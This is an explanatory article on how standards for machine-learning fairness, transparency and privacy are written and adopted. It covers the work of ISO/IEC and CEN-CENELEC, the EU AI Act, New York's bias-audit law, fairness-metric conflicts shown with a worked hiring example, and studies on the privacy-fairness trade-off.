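# How international standards for fairness, transparency and privacy in machine learning are made and adopted

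## What is a standard for a value, and who writes one?

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements, guidance or definitions for repeated use. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Most standards deal with technical matters such as screw threads or video file formats. Since about 2018, standards bodies have also written them for machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software's behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Some of these standards concern values, chiefly fairness, transparency and privacy. Their purpose is to turn values that almost everyone endorses into text that developers can follow and auditors can check.

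### Four levels, from principle to standard

Suppose an employer uses a program to score job applications, and the principle it must follow is "treat applicants fairly". Hardly anyone would object to that principle, partly because it leaves so much open. Fairness could mean that the best-qualified person gets the job, that everyone has the same chance to compete for it, or that the employer makes some allowance for past exclusion. The Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021), a think-tank report, lists equality of opportunity, priority for the worst off and just deserts among the ideas that fall under justice. It recommends working out which of them matter in a given setting before trying to build any of them into a system.

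A norm narrows the principle to a rule of conduct: do not disadvantage a protected group, meaning one the law shields from discrimination on grounds such as race or sex. In the United States, this norm has become "disparate impact" liability under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. An employer can be liable for a selection practice that produces unequal outcomes between groups, even unintentionally, unless the practice is related to the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces the Act in workplaces. Its former chair, Charlotte Burrows, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

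To tell whether an employer has kept to the norm, someone needs a measure. The best-known American one is the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). It rests on two divisions:

- selection rate = people selected from a group ÷ applicants from that group
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a program passes 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The calculation doesn't account for whether the men and women were equally qualified. Other formulas compare a program's errors instead of its selections, and can lead to a different conclusion about the same program.

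A standard specifies who must measure what, when, and what they must record. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools are this detailed, although they are binding law and not a voluntary standard. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) requires auditors to compare the race, ethnicity and sex categories that employers already report to the EEOC. New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* requires an audit to include at least the selection rate and impact ratio for each category. The published results must also include the number of applicants in each category and the number of people the auditor left out because their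 category was unknown, according to the National Law Review's summary of the final rules.

The city adopted the measure without the threshold, so the law specifies precisely how to measure inequality but not how much is too much. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), official answers to common questions, the law does not require any specific action on the result. An employer whose tool scores 0.67 therefore meets the audit duty by having the audit done and publishing the figure.

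Medicine went through the same levels much earlier. The principle is respect for a patient's autonomy, and informed consent is the norm that protects it. Bioethicists split consent into disclosure, comprehension and voluntariness, and hospital committees and review boards then had to decide what a doctor must disclose and what counts as a patient understanding it. The answers differ between emergency medicine and ordinary clinical practice, and the Atlantic Council report notes that professionals are still refining them decades later. This is a reason to expect that the first standards for AI fairness will need revision too.

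### The bodies that write them

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a non-governmental organisation in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in the United Kingdom. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does similar work for electrical and electronic technology. The two run a joint committee on information technology, and its subcommittee SC 42 writes their international standards on AI. SC 42 first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO, provides its secretariat. Output was slow at first, and in December 2020 ISO listed six published standards and 31 participating countries. The committee's current page at ISO lists 59 standards that contribute to the United Nations' development goals.

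CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their joint committee on AI is JTC 21, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts suitable international documents where they exist, many of them from SC 42, and writes its own where European law or values call for something different.

Three other organisations matter in this field:

- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that also publishes standards. Its P7000 series deals with ethical issues in autonomous and intelligent systems.
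- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and it writes technical standards in that area. Both ITU and IEEE have liaison status with SC 42, which gives them access to its documents.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary guidance, including a framework for managing AI risk. It does not represent the United States in ISO; ANSI does.

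Much of the European work supports the EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which governs the sale and use of AI systems in the European Union according to the risk they pose. The Act bans a few practices and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many recruitment tools. Providers of these systems must, among other things, manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, give users adequate information and allow for human oversight. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models and to systems such as chatbots, whose users need to know that they are dealing with a machine. The Act states most of the high-risk duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed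 to conform with the legal requirements the standard covers.

### Kinds of document, and how strongly each binds

Standards bodies publish more than standards, and press coverage often blurs the difference. ISO uses technical reports to inform: they hold survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art, and nobody can comply with one because it contains no requirements. A technical specification is for work that is still developing, or on which the members cannot yet agree a full standard. People can use it at once and send back comments, and ISO may turn it into a standard later. A full international standard gives rules, guidelines or characteristics, and has the highest standing of the three. (ISO also has faster routes for urgent needs, such as the publicly available specification, which lapses or becomes a standard after at most six years.)

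Work on bias has moved through these kinds of document in order. SC 42 produced a technical report on bias in AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 24027, in 2021, and the Bureau of Indian Standards has since prepared an Indian adoption of it. In October 2021 the committee agreed to ballot a project on treating unwanted bias in two common machine learning tasks, sorting cases into classes and predicting a number. The project became a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791, which Europe adopted in 2024. *Standardised bias*, an article on the limits of the European standards bodies' role under the AI Act, stresses that this specification is not a standard. Five years after the technical report, this line of work has yet to produce a finished full standard, though a European one, prEN 18283, is in draft. The catalogue entry in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the draft to November 2026 and says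 it covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias.

Standards also differ in what they apply to. A product requirement might set the size of a plug's pins or a test that a hiring program must pass, while a management-system standard applies to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 specifies requirements for establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system within an organisation that provides or uses AI (ISO/IEC, 2023). BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023) presents the standard as a certifiable framework within which companies can develop AI products. A certificate of this sort is evidence that a company has procedures for dealing with bias, but much weaker evidence about the selection rates of any one hiring program.

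The same text can be a standard of several bodies at once. SIST's *Information technology* (2026) records that the Slovenian standards body published the European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2026. But adoption by CEN and CENELEC does not by itself tie a text to the AI Act. JTC 21 wrote a different document for that purpose, EN 18286, on quality management. SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the Act among the legislation associated with EN 18286.

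### How ethics principles led to standards

Before any of these documents, companies such as Google and IBM, governments and academic groups published statements of principle. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) counted more than 70 in three years. On May 22, 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, announced that its 36 members and six other countries had adopted what it called the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The standard has five principles based on values and five recommendations to policymakers. Three days later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published principles that Morley and colleagues found remarkably similar to the OECD's.

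The similarity was partly in wording. In a review published the same year, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of guidelines and coded their content by hand. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and privacy in 47. The reviewers found that the same words had different meanings in different guidelines. Some guidelines treated transparency as disclosing source code, others as disclosing a system's limitations or simply the fact that an organisation was using AI. Some writers used justice to mean preventing bias, others the right to challenge a decision, and others a fair share in AI's benefits. The review covered documents in five European languages and found none from an African or South American country acting on its own, so even the vocabulary may be less widely shared than it appears.

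Morley and colleagues called the consensus "fragile" because the sets of principles have gaps and use slightly different terms. They also have no legal force, so a country or company can swap one set for another when it suits. In a survey the article cites, 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources for ethical questions.

*Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan and colleagues, 2020) makes clearer how far the principles were from usable requirements. It counts the statements in three prominent texts, sorted by strength. The categories are modelled on ISO's drafting rules, in which a requirement is something one must do, a recommendation is something one should do, and a permission is something one may do.

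| Text | Statements | Requirements | Recommendations | Permissions | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Guidelines of the European Commission's expert group | 68 | 21 | 39 | 7 | 1 |
| IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* | 43 | 13 | 29 | 0 | 1 |

The OECD's so-called standard contains no requirements that an auditor could check a company against, which fits its purpose of guiding governments in making their own policy. The European and IEEE texts go further, and both contributed to later work with more force. The Commission later proposed the AI Act, and IEEE was already developing its P7000 series. SC 42 set up a group on ethical and societal issues in 2019.

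### A plug and a value

The SC 42 group had a difficulty that committees on plugs do not have, because the parties to a standard for a value disagree about what is right, not only about a convention. Countries with different plugs all have designs that work, and although a shared one would be convenient, they argue mostly over who bears the cost of changing. Lewis and colleagues report that the SC 42 group had to avoid adopting any specific set of values, which made it hard to build on the OECD, European or IEEE principles. The group considered starting instead from ISO 26000, an older standard on social responsibility that ISO's members had already accepted. Lewis and colleagues trace the problem to differences in moral outlook, for example between traditions that start from the individual's rights and those, such as Confucianism or the southern African idea of Ubuntu, that give more weight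 to relationships and community.

People within one country can disagree just as sharply. In June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, is unconstitutional. The Justice Department says that these guidelines pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination, because unequal outcomes could make an employer liable regardless of likely intent. Burrows defends disparate impact law as a protection for qualified workers of all backgrounds. The two sides disagree about whether an employer should have to justify a low ratio between selection rates, not about how to calculate it.

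The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. New York City's audit rule rests on a city statute, so withdrawing the federal guidelines would not by itself end the duty to calculate and publish the ratio there.

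## Which research communities supply the norms, and how divided are they?

Standards committees take many of their definitions from research. The four-fifths rule came from American regulators, but academics and company researchers devised most of the other measures of fairness, as well as the common methods for explaining a model's output and for protecting the people in its training data. These researchers belong to several communities, and each has its own idea of what counts as a result. Suppose they all looked at the program that scores job applications:

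- Fairness researchers would compare its selections and errors between groups. A result for them is a new way to measure a gap, evidence of a gap in a real system, or a method that narrows one. Their main venues are the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which began in 2018, and the Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Society (AIES).
- Explainability researchers would ask why the program turned down a particular applicant. They want methods that produce an explanation, and tests of whether it is true to the model or any use to the applicant.
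- Privacy researchers, whose field grew out of cryptography and official statistics, would ask what an outsider could learn about the people in the training data. They accept a proof that limits what any attacker can learn, or an attack that works.
- AI safety researchers would ask whether the program does what its makers intended, even when someone tries to mislead it. Most of them study far more capable systems. Their results include methods for keeping such systems under control and "red-teaming" exercises, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
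- Lawyers and social scientists would ask who answers for a wrongful rejection and how recruiters actually use the score. Their results are arguments about what the law requires, and accounts of systems in use that draw on interviews or fieldwork.

Several of these communities meet at FAccT. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues labelled the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 by hand. They put 69% under fairness, 26% under transparency and 26% under accountability, with some papers under more than one heading. About 61% of the papers came from science and engineering, 30% from the humanities, social sciences and arts, and 10% from law. The team also used an algorithm to find clusters of papers that often cite one another. Fairness in machine learning, explainability, and privacy and security each formed a cluster, and social science, ethics and accountability together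 formed another.

Researchers in separate clusters can still pay attention to one another's work. Laufer and colleagues asked FAccT members to rate the conference from 1 to 5 on how well it exposed them to ideas from other disciplines, and the average was 3.95. However, only 60 of the 918 people they contacted replied, and those 60 may be the most committed members.

### Two camps, or one scattered field?

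None of the ten largest clusters in that map dealt with AI safety. Safety researchers have argued in public for years with the ethics side, roughly the fairness researchers, lawyers and social scientists above. Critics of safety research say that work on speculative catastrophes draws money and talent away from harms that are happening now. Critics of the ethics side say that nobody can build "justice" or "inclusivity" into a model without a more exact specification, which standards are meant to provide.

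In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the distance between the two fields. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one term from a list of 114 safety keywords or a list of 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was something else, which left 6,442. They labelled papers that matched only safety keywords "pure safety" and papers that matched only ethics keywords "pure ethics". Another 609 papers (9.5%) matched both lists. They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They then dropped authors with only one paper and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 who had written a paper together.

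Homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, is measured here as the share of co-authorship links that join two authors with the same label. That share was 83.1%. It would have been about half if the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had picked co-authors from this pool at random.

Roytburg and Miller compared the 83.1% figure with two null models, which are more careful baselines. In one, they kept the network fixed and shuffled the labels at random a thousand times. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but randomised whom each author was linked to. Values as high as 83.1% almost never occurred in either model (p well below 0.01), so given these labels, the preference for one's own side is real.

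The study's weak point is its labels, which depend on lists of similar terms. The safety list includes "explainability", "interpretability" and "AI transparency", while the ethics list includes "transparency" and "algorithmic audit". Someone who studies how to explain loan refusals to applicants could be labelled as either safety or ethics, depending on the wording of an abstract. The study classed 51% of the authors in its network as mixed. Roytburg and Miller define homophily by safety–safety and ethics–ethics links, but do not say how they treated the links of mixed authors. If they left those out, the 83.1% describes only people who never used the other side's vocabulary, and it exaggerates the divide.

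Their result on bridges between the two fields is also weaker than it first appears. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, but the detailed results concern authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. A few prolific people therefore connect most of this network however its members are divided, and the split between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points.

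Within five co-author links, 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Pairs of ethics authors are connected even less often, at 15.0%, while the figure for pairs of safety authors is 23.6%. Part of the apparent separation between the two groups therefore reflects how scattered ethics researchers are among themselves.

### Where the shared definitions come from

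Where researchers are based may matter more to a standards committee than the dispute between safety and ethics researchers. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) sorted 692 papers on AI bias by subject and by the first author's country. The United States accounted for 337 (48.7%) and China, in second place, for 51. The American share was 45.2% in health and highest, at 58.3%, in general fairness, which covers definitions, benchmarks and methods not tied to one application. People who study bias in medicine or language models borrow from this work.

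A committee that needs a fairness metric would look first in general fairness research, so the assumptions of one country's researchers could end up in an international text, though it is unclear whether they do. Shrestha and colleagues use citations and shared vocabulary to infer that applied work borrows from general fairness research, but they did not trace any definition from its origin into applied work. They searched mainly English-language indexes, which probably exaggerates the geographic imbalance. They acknowledge that their data do not show that geographic concentration makes the methods work less well elsewhere. Publication volume is also a poor guide to influence, since the median American paper had 13 citations and the median Canadian paper had 21.

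The people in the data are even less varied by country than the authors. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) reviewed 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and found 128 with human participants whose country they could identify. In 84% of these, all the participants came from Western countries, and in 63%, all came from the United States. One cause is the reuse of a few public datasets. Laufer and colleagues found that the three most common at FAccT were Adult Income (American earnings records), COMPAS (American re-arrest records) and German Credit. Most of the variety came from researchers who interviewed or surveyed people themselves.

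All of this research comes from people who care about fairness, but the engineers who have to apply a standard learned their trade from a different literature. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences in 2008–09 and 2018–19. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions sentence by sentence and noted every quality the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89% and efficiency in 84%. No paper mentioned justice or autonomy. Only 15% justified how the work met a need in society, and only one paper discussed possible harm.

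That sample ends in 2019 and consists of the field's most successful papers, so it shows what the field rewarded then, not practice in 2026. The sample still helps explain why a requirement to document who might be harmed can feel foreign to a developer when an accuracy target does not. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) applies a similar idea to more of computer science by labelling abstracts automatically, although Birhane and colleagues had found that automatic labelling missed the subtler values.

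### Two words for one thing

The most obvious problem with separate communities is that they use different terms for similar concerns. Roytburg and Miller note that "transparency" on the ethics side and "interpretability" on the safety side both respond to people's inability to see how a model reaches its outputs. Similarly, ethics researchers write about accountability, and safety researchers write about "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems too complex or too fast for a person to check directly.

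The terms overlap but are not equivalent. A safety researcher can make a model interpretable to the engineers who built it without helping a rejected job applicant understand the decision. If one clause of a standard asked for "interpretability" and another for "transparency", a provider might reasonably submit the same document for both, or produce two where one would do. The FAccT members who answered the survey had noticed this problem within their own conference and suggested, among other changes, a more standard set of terms.

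### Privacy noise and small groups

Conflicts between requirements are more serious, and the best-studied is between privacy and fairness. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. A number called epsilon sets the limit, and a lower epsilon means stronger protection.

Ordinarily, each person's data shifts a neural network slightly towards getting their own case right. To train the network privately, developers usually cap the size of each shift and then add random noise. Data from members of a small group tends to cause larger shifts, because the model fits them badly, so the cap removes more of what the model could have learned from them. The noise is the same size for everyone, and a small group has fewer examples to offset it.

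In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) give a rough formula in which a group's signal grows with the square root of its size while the noise stays constant. A group a quarter as large therefore has half the signal. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) includes a lower bound on expected unfairness that also depends on the square root of group size. The bound is proportional to 1/(ε√(np)), where n is the number of people in the data and p is the minority's share of them. Halving ε doubles the bound, as does cutting p to a quarter of its value.

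Experiments mostly find that private training widens the accuracy gap between groups, with exceptions. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained with and without differential privacy on six datasets, at an epsilon of 5. Privacy lowered overall accuracy on all six and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four, though one of those four compares handwritten digits, not people. The result also depended on the measure used. On the Adult dataset, privacy widened the gap in accuracy but not the gap in how well the model ranked people.

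An earlier team suggested that the problem would largely disappear if developers chose their training settings specifically for the private model. Demelius and colleagues found that this narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets but removed the added unfairness on only one. Trying many settings also leaks some private information.

Suleymanov and colleagues found much larger losses in smaller subgroups, which they formed by splitting people by both group and true outcome. They compared ordinary models with private ones. In one set of tests on bank marketing data, accuracy for people with a favourable outcome fell by 55 percentage points among the under-25s and by 43 points among everyone older, to below 5% in both groups. Because the task had only two possible answers, the private model gave the unfavourable answer to more than 95% of the people who should have had the favourable one. Accuracy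 rose for people whose true outcome was unfavourable.

The losses were nearly as large for the older, privileged group, so they don't affect only minorities. The results are still a reason for caution about fairness metrics, because a hiring program can have an excellent impact ratio while rejecting nearly all qualified applicants from both groups. Most of the fairness scores in these experiments improved under privacy, and Suleymanov and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to accuracy falling for everyone.

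The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, who show that noise can widen a gap between groups, leave it alone or close it, depending on the data. They measure how easily the best possible classifier could tell the two outcomes apart within each group. For simple bell-shaped data this separability is

C = d² / (8(σ² + η²))

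where d is the distance between the averages for the two outcomes, σ² is the natural spread within each outcome, and η² is the amount of noise. Unfairness is the difference in C between the groups. Putting the values from two of their examples into the formula gives:

| Example | Noise η² | C, group P | C, group Q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy hurts | 0 | 5.76 | 4.50 | 1.26 |
| Privacy hurts | 1 | 4.93 | 1.05 | 3.88 |
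| Privacy helps | 0 | 0.42 | 11.52 | 11.10 |
| Privacy helps | 1 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

In the first example, group Q's outcomes lie close together with little natural spread, so a modest amount of noise makes them much harder to tell apart while barely affecting group P. In the second, noise nearly closes the gap by making the better-served group almost as hard to classify as the other. Nichani and colleagues find that in some cases of this kind a developer can get more fairness at the same accuracy. This does not contradict the findings on small groups, because the formula describes the best classifier one could build with plenty of data and does not include group size.

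Small groups would still be at risk without privacy protection. Suleymanov and colleagues also tested attacks that try to determine whether a given person was in the training data, and found that they succeeded most often against the smallest subgroups. The people who may lose the most accuracy from privacy protection are therefore often those who most need that protection.

Designing a model for both privacy and fairness can help. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* reproduces results by Pannekoek and Spigler for the Adult data at an epsilon of 0.1, a very strict privacy setting. A neural network built to be private and fair reached 83.0% accuracy, against 84.1% for an ordinary one, and cut the gap in favourable predictions from 0.131 to 0.048. In logistic regression, a simpler model, designing for both lowered accuracy by almost nine points. These figures are for the whole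 population, so they may not show losses in subgroups like the ones above.

If one group of experts drafts a standard's privacy clause and another drafts its fairness clause, a provider could satisfy both with a model that works badly for some of the people it is used to assess. Requiring providers to report accuracy for each subgroup after applying the privacy protection would reveal this problem. Reliable figures would require enough people in each subgroup, which is hard to achieve for the groups that matter most here.

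### Gaps that nobody owns

Some subjects are on no community's research agenda. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) checked which protected characteristics appear in 36 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use, and which ones researchers had tested in 280 experiments. All the human rights charters and discrimination laws they consulted protect religion, but none of the datasets recorded it. Three datasets had information on disability or health, but no experiment used it as a protected characteristic. If a standard called for testing for religious bias, providers would find few published methods to rely on.

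Privacy rules are part of the reason. EU data protection law generally prohibits the processing of data on religion and health, which protects people from exposure but also makes it harder to find out whether a system discriminates against them. Simson and colleagues think this is only a partial explanation and also blame habit, because researchers use whatever the standard datasets contain. Researchers also rarely treat wealth as a protected characteristic, even though data on it is often available. If habit is the main cause, this gap lies inside fairness research, and more co-authorship with safety or privacy researchers would not obviously close it.

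The lack of research on enforcement is more likely to be a result of division between research communities. Laufer and colleagues found that FAccT papers on accountability mostly proposed technical auditing tools or standards for industry to apply to itself. Few dealt with regulation or how to make companies comply. Those questions need lawyers and computer scientists to work together, and law made up only a tenth of the papers.

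### Has fragmentation harmed a standard?

Roytburg and Miller believe the divide has already harmed policy. As examples, they say that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias, and that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics offers few technical solutions and does not address long-term catastrophic risk. But they did not examine how these documents were written, and the omissions may have other causes, such as sponsors asking for a narrower scope.

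Co-authorship is also an indirect guide to influence. Researchers can read and cite each other for years without writing a paper together, and a standards committee can take a fairness metric from one literature and a privacy definition from another even if the researchers behind them have never met. Who sits on the committee and what they have read matter more than who has written papers together.

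Specialisation has benefits too. Differential privacy came from people who worked on a narrow question until they had a definition that supports proofs, and a broad coalition probably would not have got there sooner. Work that combines fields can be shallow. One FAccT member complained in the survey that people read a handful of papers outside their own expertise and then think they can produce new scholarship. So remedies such as joint conference tracks, shared benchmarks or funding for mixed teams have drawbacks, and would need to produce better results than specialists who consult each other when necessary.

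None of the studies above tests whether fragmentation has harmed a standard. They measure who writes with whom, where researchers work and whom they study. The privacy experiments show that two reasonable requirements can conflict in a model, but they do not examine any actual standard. Showing harm would require evidence that a particular clause was defective, that another community had already published the correction, and that the drafters missed it because they did not know that work. Comparing texts on similar subjects by mixed and specialist drafting groups would also help.

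The European draft on bias, prEN 18283, would be a good test case. A researcher could trace each of its measures to the literature it came from, then apply them to models trained with and without differential privacy. If a private model passed while rejecting nearly every qualified applicant, that would be a defect privacy researchers had already described in print. The researcher would still have to ask the drafters whether they had missed that work, or knew about it and chose to leave the problem to another standard.

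## Why can a standard not settle on one measure of fairness?

The European draft on bias, prEN 18283, leaves each provider to choose its own fairness metric. One reason is that several of the best-known metrics conflict when one group has a larger share of qualified people than another, as researchers proved in 2016. A standard that required all of them would therefore usually be impossible to meet. A committee could still pick one metric, but it would then be deciding which kind of unfairness matters most in hiring, lending and medicine alike.

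### One hiring program, several verdicts

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and that 500 people in group A and 200 in group B are qualified. A program selects 80% of the qualified people in each group and wrongly selects 10% of the rest. A confusion matrix counts its decisions by kind:

| Decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positives, TP) | 400 | 160 |
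| Qualified but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified but selected (false positives, FP) | 50 | 80 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 450 | 720 |

The common fairness metrics compare the groups on different fractions taken from this table:

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, (TP + FP) ÷ (TP + FP + FN + TN).
- Equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates, TP ÷ (TP + FN). This is the share of qualified people whom the program selects.
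- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, FP ÷ (FP + TN). The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the program selects. (Equal false positive rates alone go by the name of predictive equality.)
- Predictive parity requires an equal TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of selected people who are qualified.

The same program passes some of these tests and fails others:

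| Test | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 45% | 24% | Fails |
| Four-fifths rule (ratio of at least 0.8) | | 0.53 | Fails |
| Equality of opportunity | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Equalised odds | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% | Passes |
| Predictive parity | 88.9% | 66.7% | Fails |

Qualified applicants have the same chance of being selected in either group, which is a good argument that the program is fair. But a recruiter would notice that one in three of the people selected from group B can't do the job, compared with one in nine from group A. The recruiter might start to distrust the program's choices from group B, including the good ones. Judged only by overall accuracy, the program works slightly better for group B, because it gets 88% of decisions right for group B and 85% for group A.

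To pass the four-fifths rule, the program would have to select 360 people from group B, 120 more than it does now. Only 40 of the people it rejected from that group are qualified, so at least 80 of the extra 120 would be unqualified. The employer could instead cut the number selected from group A from 450 to 300, but it would then turn away at least 100 qualified people. Even a program that made no mistakes would fail the rule, because it would select 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, a ratio of 0.40.

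That objection to the rule assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. In practice, "qualified" usually means that a past manager hired someone or rated them well. Suppose managers underrated group B, and 200 of its 800 "unqualified" members could do the job. If the program selects 10% of those 200, the same rate as for the rest of the 800, it selects 180 of the 400 people in group B who are actually qualified. Its true positive rate for group B is then 45%, but the rate calculated from the company's records is still 80%. Every metric in the table except the two based on selection rates depends on those records.

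This is why a selection ratio is useful as a warning sign even when it is a poor target. American regulators have used the four-fifths rule in roughly this way.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds takes one line of algebra. Call the share of a group that is qualified its base rate, p. Then

selection rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

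If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap between their selection rates is the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the example that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the program selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it no better than chance at identifying qualified people.

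Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, proved a similar result about predictive parity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016). The proof rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier that selects at least some qualified people:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate

where v is the share of selected people who are qualified. If two groups have different base rates but the same v, they can't also have the same true and false positive rates. The exception is a program that never selects an unqualified person, so that v is 100%. In the example, the employer could raise v for group B to 88.9% and still find 160 qualified people, but only by cutting the unqualified people selected from 80 to 20. The false positive rate in group B would then be 2.5%, a quarter of group A's.

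Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, and better data would not have settled which measure of fairness a court should care about.

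Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved the corresponding result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score between 0 and 1 is calibrated if, in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified, and so on for every score. A calibrated score can have the same average for qualified people in both groups, and the same average for unqualified people in both groups, only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

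Calibrated scores in a group must add up to the number of qualified people in it. If a fraction p of the group is qualified, and qualified people average a score of y while unqualified people average x, then py + (1 − p)x = p. If x and y are the same in both groups, then x = 1 − y from group A, where 50% are qualified, and x = (1 − y)/4 from group B, where 20% are. Both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, so every qualified person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

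Allowing some tolerance would not generally resolve the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. More accurate systems would ease this conflict but not the one with demographic parity, since even the flawless program has a ratio of 0.40.

### What the documents require

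Four documents are directly relevant to the choice of metric. SC 42 produced the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), and the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). The other two are IEEE 7003, a full standard on algorithmic bias that IEEE published in January 2025, and the European draft.

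| Document | Metric | Threshold | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24027 | Describes several | None | Nobody has to |
| TS 12791 | Any appropriate one, with reasons | Fixed before testing | The organisation |
| IEEE 7003 | None prescribed | None prescribed | The developer |
| prEN 18283 | One for each risk, with reasons | Fixed before testing | The provider |

TR 24027 is a technical report, so it serves as a reference and contains no requirements. It has sections on the confusion matrix, equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality. Predictive parity has no section of its own, but there is one for other metrics. The report defines 23 types of bias, according to *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023), a set of slides by a delegate to the international and European committees. Countries are still adopting the report, and Singapore issued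 it as a national technical reference in 2026, according to Singapore Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026).

TS 12791 contains requirements. Its final draft, which is public and on which national bodies voted between June and September 2024, requires an organisation to set tolerances for "functional correctness", the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision needed. These tolerances, such as a maximum false positive rate, must be testable, and the organisation must set them before evaluating the system and justify them in writing. It must then compare correctness between groups, using metrics such as those in TR 24027, and record why it chose those metrics. If correctness differs between groups, it must explain the difference and make the information available to "relevant stakeholders".

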